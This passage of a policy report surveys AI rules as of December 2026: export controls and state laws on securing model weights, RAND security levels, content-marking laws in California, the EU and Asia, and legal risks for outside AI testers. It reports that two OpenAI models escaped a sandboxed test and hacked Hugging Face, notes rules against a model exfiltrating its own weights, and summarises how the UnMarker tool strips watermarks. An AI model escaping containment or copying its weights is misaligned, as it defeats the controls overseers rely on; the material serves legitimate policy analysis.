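| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53 | Duty to follow a published plan, with audits | Starts on 1 January 2028 |
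| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Duty to act | In force |

### From reports to export controls

Executive Order 14110 only required developers to report how they protected their weights. A week before Biden left office, BIS, the Commerce office that had run the reporting program, went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (BIS, 2025). A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published the weights.

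The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the definition JD Supra quotes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, points out that the rule did not control weights that anyone could already download, or the weights of a closed model less powerful than the best open one. The threshold could therefore rise without any action by BIS. If the best open model was as capable as a model that takes 3×10^26 operations to train, a company could export the weights of a closed model trained with 2×10^26. The second exception makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

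For the weights it did control, BIS required a license to send them to any other country. The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and the UK. Companies based in the listed countries could receive weights without a license, but only if they stored them in a facility that met detailed security conditions. Among other things, the operator had to:

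- keep the weights on devices that no other organization used;
- vet people with unescorted access to the data center, and run a program to detect and manage insider threats;
- have an accredited outside assessor confirm every year that the facility met federal security controls;
- have no windows in the server core, and use either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time;
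- limit how fast information could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights, directly or indirectly.

The last condition relies on the large size of the weight files. If the connection out of a network is slow enough, a thief needs months to copy the weights, which gives the operator more time to notice. Under the rule, operators had to work out the output rate each interface needed for its legitimate job and cap it there. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the operator had to offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface.

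Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the stricter requirement would apply to any interface that could send out at least about 127 kilobytes per second. A chatbot that sends each user 400 bytes of text per second would reach that rate with about 320 simultaneous users. Almost any commercial chatbot would therefore have needed the narrow kind of interface.

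These conditions are the closest legal equivalent of pledge 3 that any US agency has written, and some are stricter than the pledge. The companies had promised an insider-threat program that matched the protection they gave their own trade secrets, whereas BIS required one that followed a federal guide.

But BIS was regulating exports, so a developer that kept its weights on servers in the United States did not have to meet any of the conditions. US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, but BIS exempted the permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries. A laboratory in California could therefore give a foreign engineer on its permanent staff access to the weights without a license.

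### Did the export rule ever take effect?

The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

Commerce's press release did not repeal the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement's effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that Commerce had published two versions of the press release, one in which it "announced" a rescission and another in which it "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the "initiated" version was correct and that the rule would stay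 in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department had finished the formal rescission process.

GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. It also decided that Commerce's policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that Commerce was acting as if it had repealed the rule, which changed the rights and obligations of every company the rule covered.

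GAO's reasoning is persuasive, and it means the rule was still legally in force when both deadlines passed. Exporters who relied on the exception for listed countries were therefore formally bound by the security conditions for about ten months in 2026. But BIS is not known to have started enforcing the rule in response to GAO, and nobody checked whether exporters complied.

BIS completed the rescission on 19 November 2026 with a new rule that took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule removed the control on model weights and the license exception that carried the security conditions. It also removed a special authorization for data centers that had included the same conditions, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS is taking comments until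 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

The parts of the 2025 rule that BIS kept concern chips, as do the new restrictions. BIS (2026) presents the new restrictions as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. A Chinese company may find it harder to train a model on American chips in Malaysia, but no US developer has a new duty to stop that company from stealing a finished model.

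### What the states require

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer's protections to be "appropriate in light of the risks" from the model, including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded group, often working for a government, that can stay hidden in a network for months. Defenses against ordinary criminals alone would not have met this duty. However, the bill required only "reasonable" protections, so a court might have had to decide how much a private company should spend to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

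SB 53 has no such standard. A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover both employees and outsiders, but the company decides how capable an attacker to prepare for. "Unreleased" most naturally refers to weights the developer has not published, even if the public can use the model through a website.

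If a developer writes in its framework that only 40 named employees can access its weights, and an investigation finds that 400 can, the developer has violated SB 53. A rival that promises "industry-standard access controls" could give 400 people access and probably comply. Developers also have a better excuse for being vague about weight security than about other parts of the framework, because the law lets them redact details to protect their cybersecurity.

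The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It required a plan with "reasonable" protections against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors". The company would still have written the plan, but would have had to address the most capable attackers. The final version largely follows SB 53, as does the Illinois law.

Illinois adds a check that could matter a good deal for weight security. From 2028, an independent auditor will be able to compare the unredacted security section of a framework with what the company does. In the example above, the auditor could find the 360 extra people without waiting for an employee to report them. The auditor could say much less about the rival's access controls.

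### The EU's duty and the attackers it covers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions theft, accidental leaks and unauthorized releases, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, but the article requires only "adequate" protection. As with testing, the AI Office can disagree with a developer about what counts as adequate.

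The voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the big developers have signed, gives the word more content. A signatory must first set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a government, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The signatory then has to take measures that meet the goal:

- **Access:** It keeps a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypts them, and limits which people and programs can reach them.
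- **Insiders:** It runs background checks on people who could get at the weights, and guards against a model copying its own weights out of the company.
- **Outside checks:** The Code provides for independent security reviews, staged break-ins and rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code still covers all three parts of pledge 3 in more detail than the pledge did. It also treats the AI system itself as a possible insider threat, which the companies did not do in 2023.

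The Code's list of attackers is easier to judge against a scale that RAND, a US research organization, proposed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels. Each level should be enough to stop a particular class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
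| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers that the Code names roughly match RAND's SL3. A March 2025 draft explicitly set SL3 as the minimum, but the final text does not mention RAND's levels. A foreign intelligence service is arguably an "expected" attacker for any company with one of the world's best models, in which case the goal should be SL4 or higher. A signatory will probably prefer the narrower reading, because moving from SL3 to SL4 means preparing for an attack with ten times the staff and budget.

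RAND thought that companies could not reach SL5 with the technology of the time and would need help from governments. That is a decent reason for lawmakers not to require SL5, but it doesn't explain why no law in force names SL4 or anything like it, even though governments that restrict chip exports to China evidently regard a foreign state as a serious rival. The bill that came closest was SB 1047, which referred to advanced persistent threats.

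BIS didn't name a level in the Diffusion Rule either, but several of the rule's conditions, such as tightly controlled interfaces and insider-threat programs, resemble RAND's recommendations. Developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to place them on the scale. Their average score of 17% on pledge 3, given in Wang and colleagues' published abstract, reflects this.

### What the laws leave out

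Developers may still publish their weights. The Diffusion Rule's security guidelines did not apply to "intentional publication", and the state laws require security plans only for unreleased weights. In the EU, a developer of a model with systemic risk must protect the weights only until it publishes them. The Code also exempts a closed model from its security measures if a more capable model is already available for download. Lawmakers thus kept the companies' position in Pledge 3, which did not restrict deliberate publication either.

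Models that a company keeps for its own use are a larger gap. The EU's duty probably doesn't apply to a model that never reaches the EU market. SB 53 does cover the weights of such models, but only at developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing could train a model with 3×10^26 operations and use it only for its own research in San Francisco. Neither law would require the start-up to secure the weights or even to write a plan, although the model might be worth stealing.

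The frontier AI laws also don't always require a company to report a theft. In California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a criminal group copies a developer's best model and sells it, months may pass before anyone is hurt, and until then the developer has no duty to report the theft on that ground. The same is probably true in New York and Illinois. New York's original bill would have covered theft that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt yet.

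The EU Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention theft either. The Code fills this gap for its signatories, who must normally report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, within five days of learning of it. Meta, which didn't sign, could argue that it has no such deadline. A publicly traded company may have to tell its investors about a serious theft, but that rule protects shareholders, and officials would learn of the theft only when the public did.

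### Has anything tested these rules?

No theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known. Companies must report few such thefts, so this is weak evidence that none happened. The AI Office came closest to an official test of security in August 2026, when it sent developers a request for information on how they protect their models.

Some companies take much of a model's value without touching its weights. In distillation, a company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer could meet RAND's highest security level for its weights and still lose capabilities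 this way, because distillation needs only the model's answers. The Diffusion Rule required some interfaces to be secure against "model extraction attacks", which arguably include distillation, but this requirement would have applied only to facilities covered by the rule's security conditions.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came closer to the subject of pledge 3. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and hacked into the company, which hosts open-source AI tools. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* reports that they reached internal data sets and company credentials, but does not mention stolen weights. There is also no sign that the models copied their own weights out of OpenAI. But they got through the kind of barrier that a developer might rely on to prevent such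 copying. RAND's scale counts human experts and their budgets, so it may need revising if attackers can use models this capable.

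## Where must AI-generated content now be marked?

California, the EU, China, South Korea and India all require some marking of AI-generated content. Lawmakers have been far more willing to regulate this than how companies guard model weights. California's law follows pledge 5, on marking audio and visual content, almost point by point, and the EU's also covers text. None of these laws can guarantee that a mark will survive editing or that the person who sees the content will learn of the mark.

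Pledge 5 had three parts: a watermark or provenance data, an identifier of the service or model, and a public detection tool. The laws in force in early December 2026 match those parts to different degrees:

| | What the service must mark | Identifier of the service or model | Public detection tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 5 | Sound and pictures | Yes | Yes, for the company's own content |
| California | Sound, images and video | Yes, with the version, time and a unique code | Yes, free of charge |
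| EU | Sound, images, video and text | Not in Article 50 | Not in Article 50 |
| China | Sound, images, video, text and virtual scenes | Yes, in the file's metadata | No, but platforms must check for marks |
| South Korea | Output of generative AI, with clearer labels for realistic content | No | No |
| India | Sound, images and video | Yes | No, but large platforms must check uploads |

### California's AI Transparency Act

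State Senator Josh Becker's SB 942 became law in 2024. The original text, in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each such provider had three main duties:

- **Hidden disclosure:** It had to embed the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier in the images, video and sound its system created.
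- **Visible disclosure:** It had to let users add a clear label identifying the content as AI-generated.
- **Detection tool:** It had to offer a free tool in which anyone could upload a file or paste a link to check whether the provider's system had created or altered the content.

The first and third duties closely resemble pledge 5. The White House text calls for "tools or APIs", and California requires a tool that also has an API. SB 942 barred the tool from revealing provenance data that could be linked to a user. Like the pledge, the act does not require text to be marked, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that generate text.

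The pledge's scope depended on how powerful a model was, whereas SB 942's depended on how many users it had. The act also omitted the pledge's exception for content that nobody would mistake for reality, so providers had to mark even an obvious cartoon.

SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August, the day the EU's marking rules began to apply. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives the date as 1 August, but the statute and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) both give 2 August.

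### What changed after two months

The original duties had been in force for 59 days when Governor Newsom signed another of Becker's bills, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026. It took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the threshold of a million users, so the act now covers any generative AI system publicly accessible in California. An exemption that had included films, television and "interactive experiences" now covers only video games without user-generated content.

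SB 1000 kept the hidden disclosure, which must now also show whether the system created or altered the content. Minor changes such as cropping and resizing don't count as alterations. The detection tool became a "disclosure verification tool", and a provider may send people to a suitable third-party tool instead of building its own. This could help viewers a good deal, because a provider's own tool only has to recognize that provider's content, and someone who didn't know which of ten services had made a picture might have to try ten tools.

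California's SB 942 no longer requires providers to offer users the option of a visible label. Becker's first version of the bill had required visible marks on all covered content and made providers register with the state, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). By August 2024 the bill had changed enough for several industry groups to drop their opposition. In their letter, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), they said the amendments and the delayed start had eased their concerns about technical feasibility.

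Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the June version of SB 1000. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise liked much of the bill, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. Becker has a point, since many generators will not label anything. But his argument applies equally to hidden marks once social media platforms display the marks they find, because users will then see notices on only some posts.

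SB 1000 also exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029, with a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the exemption. Disability Rights California told the committee that someone with ALS might use an AI voice in place of natural speech. Marking that voice would misdescribe the person's own words as synthetic and could reveal a disability. From 2029, however, the hidden disclosure must indicate whether a system is assistive technology, which could also reveal the user's disability.

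### Licensees and penalties

Under SB 942, a company that licensed its image generator to others had to require licensees by contract to keep the marking function. If it discovered that a licensee had disabled the function, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours.

SB 1000 allows more time for repairs. Suppose a provider learns at noon on Monday 7 December that an advertising firm has switched off the marks in its copy of the system. The provider has 72 hours, until noon on Thursday, to end the license or send the firm a notice. If it sends the notice at the last minute, the firm has another 96 hours, until noon on Monday 14 December, to restore the marks or stop using the system. The firm must then report what it did, and if it doesn't, the provider must report the firm to California's attorney general. The firm could therefore produce unmarked pictures for a week after the provider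 found out. Providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, so the firm could continue for much longer if the provider never noticed.

SB 942 set the penalty at $5,000 per violation and made each day a separate violation, so a provider that ignored one duty for a year could owe $1.825 million. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but that sum could bankrupt one of the small developers that SB 1000 brought under the act.

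### Later duties for platforms and cameras

Viewers can't see a hidden mark, so they need someone to check for it and tell them the result. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires this of social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must check content for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and tell users when the data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content. They must also let users inspect the data, and may not knowingly remove it if keeping it is technically feasible.

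In December 2026, providers in California must embed hidden marks in AI-generated content but do not have to offer a visible label. Platforms do not yet have to show viewers what the marks contain, so a viewer who wants to know has to check the picture with a verification tool.

Becker also worried that platforms would miss some marks. AB 853 only requires them to read provenance data that follows common standards, and he said SB 942 did not require providers to use such standards. He may have overstated the problem, since SB 942 already called for disclosures "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". SB 1000 is clearer and requires marks that comply with those standards or are interoperable with them.

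AB 853 also places duties on two other groups. From January 2027, websites that offer generative models for download may not knowingly provide any that don't embed the required marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that the devices embed by default a record of which device captured the content, where technically feasible. The aim is to mark genuine photographs as well as artificial ones, so that people will be suspicious of an image with neither kind of mark.

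Washington State is due to start similar labeling in January 2027, and Oregon and New York could follow, according to KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026). Congress could still override parts of these state laws. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act could well suspend a requirement to build hidden marks into AI systems, because that requirement arguably regulates how companies develop AI. The draft probably would not suspend the rules for platforms and cameras.

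### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 divides the work between "providers", which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", which use them professionally.

Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Standard editing that doesn't substantially change the content is exempt. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* (2026) lists color correction, minor cropping and AI-assisted translation as examples.

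Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI-generated or manipulated images, sound and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, as when a newspaper's editors check an AI-written article.

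An advertising agency that decides on its own to put an AI-generated copy of a real actor in a client's advertisement must label it, according to the Commission's guidelines as summarized in Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* (2026). A teenager who makes a similar video as a joke has no duty under Article 50 because they are not acting professionally. In both cases, the company behind the video generator must still mark the file, even if it has no office in the EU, as long as it could foresee that people would use the output there.

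Article 50 covers a broader range of content than pledge 5 but otherwise requires less. A mark that identifies a picture only as "AI-generated" could satisfy the article, whereas the companies had promised to identify the service or model as well. The article also does not require a public detection tool.

The voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling fills in some of the detail. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June 2026, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), less than eight weeks before the duties began. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models that Meta refused to sign. Companies can use it to demonstrate compliance, and Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point. The chairs of the group that negotiated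 its marking and detection rules described them as aligned with California's act, according to the California State Senate, so a company can probably use much the same system in both markets.

### What applied in August and what in December

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, six days after the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) stresses that the extension covered only this duty.

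An image generator launched in June could therefore produce unmarked pictures until the start of December, while one launched on 3 August had to mark them from launch. A company that used either system to publish a deepfake on 3 August had to label it that day. Deepfakes created before 2 August need no label, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026).

The marking duty appears to have begun in December as scheduled. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported its start that day, though it wrongly implied that all of Article 50 was new. The same duty now applies to older and newer systems. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the maximum fine is €15 million or more depending on turnover, the same as for general-purpose models. In California, a provider that neglected one duty would have to accrue daily penalties for more than eight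 years to owe $15 million.

### Marking text

The EU requires marking for text, which pledge 5 left out. But text is hard to mark because a sentence has far fewer places to hide a signal than a picture, which has millions of pixels.

One common method of marking AI-generated text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word and nudges the model toward words in the favored half. In ordinary text, about half of the words would be favored by chance. If the nudge raises this to three-quarters, a 200-word passage will contain about 150 favored words, which unmarked writing would practically never reach. A 12-word sentence would contain about nine, but a detector that flagged sentences with at least that many would also wrongly flag about 7% of human-written sentences of that length. Paraphrasing the passage with another program can also remove most of the pattern.

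*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark the text that its Claude models write. It also reports that experts reject claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

### China, South Korea and India

China's labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and are the broadest of the five. AI services must visibly label text, sound, images and video that could mislead the public, and must add a hidden record to the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploads for that record and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. A service may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labeling, but it must keep a log for at least six months.

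South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies that offer generative AI to label its output since 22 January 2026. Labels on realistic sound, images and video must be clear enough for people to notice. The duty falls on the company that provides the AI service, so a film studio that only uses such a service to make a scene does not have to label it under the act. A company that ignores the rule currently risks little because the government has set a grace period on fines.

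India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic sound, images or video must label the result prominently and embed lasting metadata with a unique identifier, where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads.

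All three countries require labels that people can see or hear. Neither pledge 5 nor California's current act requires such labels, and the EU requires them only from deployers.

### Do the marks survive?

Provenance data attached to a file is easily lost, even by accident. A screenshot, for example, copies the pixels into a new file without that data. A watermark in the pixels is harder to remove because it survives file conversion and can be designed to withstand cropping or compression. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, however, wrote that screenshot tools, compression and ordinary editing programs can strip watermarks fairly easily. It cited no test results for this, and some watermarks are much harder to remove than others.

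Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, published UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks, and tested it on seven image watermarking schemes. Invisible watermarks must leave traces in an image's frequency patterns, meaning how sharply and how often its brightness and color vary. UnMarker disturbs those patterns without visibly spoiling the image, and the attacker needs neither the watermark's secret key nor access to its detector. After the attack, the detector for the most resilient scheme recognized only 43% of the marked images. Companies' private schemes may do better, but UnMarker was meant to work against invisible watermarks in general.

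A forger can also add a mark to a genuine photograph. The Assembly committee describes feeding the photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. A politician could use this trick to make a real but embarrassing photograph look artificial. SB 1000 reduces the risk slightly by not requiring providers to mark content that they have changed only in minor ways, but it doesn't forbid them to mark it.

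Platforms have also been poor at passing on the marks that do survive. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials, to eight social media services. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open. In a larger test that autumn, the news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on several platforms, which correctly labeled about 30% of them. The platforms in both tests had promised to label such content but had no legal duty to do so in California or the EU. Repeating the tests after 1 January 2027 would show whether AB 853 makes a difference.

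### What a law can demand of a "robust" mark

The companies promised "robust" mechanisms in 2023 without defining the word. The EU's Article 50 uses the same word, and California requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". UnMarker's results suggest that few watermarks would meet California's requirement if they had to withstand a determined attacker.

However, both laws limit the duty to what is technically feasible, and that limit will probably decide most cases. A provider whose watermark survives compression and cropping but not UnMarker could argue that nothing better was available. A provider that relied on metadata alone would have a weaker case, since a single screenshot removes metadata and more durable methods exist. As watermarks improve, providers will have to meet a higher standard under the same wording. Someone will have to test whether their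 watermarks meet it, but neither law specifies which edits a mark must withstand or how often a detector must find it.

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures Governor Newsom signed on 30 September. The ban may deter businesses that want to pass off AI-generated pictures as photographs. It will do much less against anonymous fraudsters, who can also run a downloaded model that never adds a mark.

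## Which promises never became duties?

No frontier AI law requires a company to reward outsiders who find flaws (pledge 4), warn its rivals about new dangers (half of pledge 2), study AI's effects on society (pledge 7) or work on problems such as cancer and climate change (pledge 8). Pledges 1, 6 and 7 also include promises on bias, and lawmakers did write duties on bias, but mostly for employers, lenders and others who use AI to make decisions about people. In 2026 Colorado repealed the most ambitious American set of these duties before it took effect, and the EU postponed its own.

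### Rewards for finding flaws

None of the frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois, South Korea and the EU requires every large developer to run a bounty program that covers its models, although that would be a fairly easy way for a legislature to turn pledge 4 into a duty. The closest provision is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which lets signatories use an equivalent security measure instead of offering rewards.

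From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to have a policy for handling outsiders' reports of flaws, provide a contact address for those reports and fix vulnerabilities without delay. A separate duty to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw was due to start in September 2026. The Act's preamble mentions bug bounties only as an option.

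The Act concerns security weaknesses, whereas pledge 4 included "unsafe behaviors". A chatbot app's maker must deal with a tester's report that the app leaks other users' files, but the Act probably doesn't apply if the tester finds that it explains how to grow a pathogen. A chatbot that people reach only through a website may fall outside the Act altogether.

California's SB 53 creates another reporting channel by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. This helps someone who sees a catastrophe developing but does little for someone who finds an ordinary flaw, because few flaws meet the law's definition of an incident and the state doesn't pay for reports.

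### The legal risks for outside testers

Outsiders who look for flaws uninvited may get into legal trouble. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid trying to get around safeguards, and a company can close the account of anyone who does. A tester who opens a second account to continue may worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

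The Library of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, a group of researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research, which tests for harmful outputs such as biased or sexually explicit content. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group that also wanted protection for testers, wrote to the Copyright Office that more than 350 AI researchers and professionals had signed an open letter saying that fear of legal action was discouraging such work.

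The Library refused the exemption on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, who found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201 (Federal Register, 2024). For example, if a company bans a researcher, an exemption from copyright law doesn't restore her account. Opponents had also objected that the proposed wording was so broad it could cover Blu-ray players.

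The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department office that advises on exemptions from section 1201, had supported one for this research. It agreed that the section did not reach most of the research, but thought certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed the researchers who said the law was deterring them.

The refusal still gave testers some support. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the reasoning behind it implies that common techniques don't violate section 1201. That should reassure a university lawyer. But the anti-hacking law and the companies' terms of service are unchanged, and a court could still disagree about an unusual technique.

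Security researchers have somewhat better protection. The Library renewed their own exemption from section 1201 in 2024, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research. A tester who makes a chatbot reveal a stranger's password could probably rely on both, but showing that it ranks women's job applications below men's is not obviously security research. Neither measure stops a company from suing over its terms of service.

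Perlmutter and the Librarian of Congress both suggested that Congress take up the subject, but no federal law protecting these testers is known to have followed. The next round of exemptions is due to end in autumn 2027. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate legally against them if they meet certain conditions. This is the clearest protection so far, though it depends on a company signing the code and accepting the evaluator.

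### Warnings between rivals

The part of pledge 2 about sharing information with governments became fairly precise duties to report incidents, but sharing between companies still depends on voluntary arrangements, chiefly the Frontier Model Forum. Ten of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments are not members, and neither is xAI.

In March 2025 all of the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing information. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its later *Progress Update*, it covers:

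- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, such as information about who is trying to break into models and how;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

The Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety methods, which is more concrete than anything in pledge 2. But the agreement lets each member decide whether to share, and the evidence that it works comes from the Forum itself.

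The companies are cautious partly because of antitrust law, under which courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Suppose one company discovers a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model. Telling the rival how to block it is unlikely to harm customers. But if the two companies agree to delay their next models by two months, they are limiting what they sell, and courts may treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits.

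A safety motive is not a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so if an unlawful delay cost ten million subscribers $10 each, the companies could owe $300 million.

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a company's lawyers need time to examine each proposed exchange, and busy researchers may not bother to ask. Official advice can take months. In late 2024, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation of their models, and had not discussed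 how to counter it.

Meserole's testimony is good evidence of what the members avoided, but weaker evidence that the law required them to avoid it. Companies have other reasons to keep secrets from competitors, and antitrust law is a respectable reason to give in public. Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, invited the companies to bring him their concerns. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

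These officials were responding mainly to proposals for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had unlawfully agreed to develop AI more slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Pledge 2 asked for much less than a slowdown, so antitrust law is a weaker excuse for not sharing a jailbreak warning than for refusing to coordinate releases.

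### The proposed antitrust exemption

A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would protect both kinds of cooperation. The bill, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would let companies exchange information or help each other to deal with six kinds of risk, including weapons, loss of control over AI, theft or distillation by countries such as China, and models that improve themselves dangerously. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction.

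A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Even then, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop the cooperation if it was likely to make the risks worse overall. The bill also states that the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts. It includes no such statement about agreements to delay a model, although a company that used a delay to raise prices would struggle to prove that security was its purpose.

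Just Security's article argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but it comes from people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, so it is hardly neutral. The safeguards look substantial, but they also make the bill less reassuring to companies, since a company might need an expensive lawsuit to show that it qualified.

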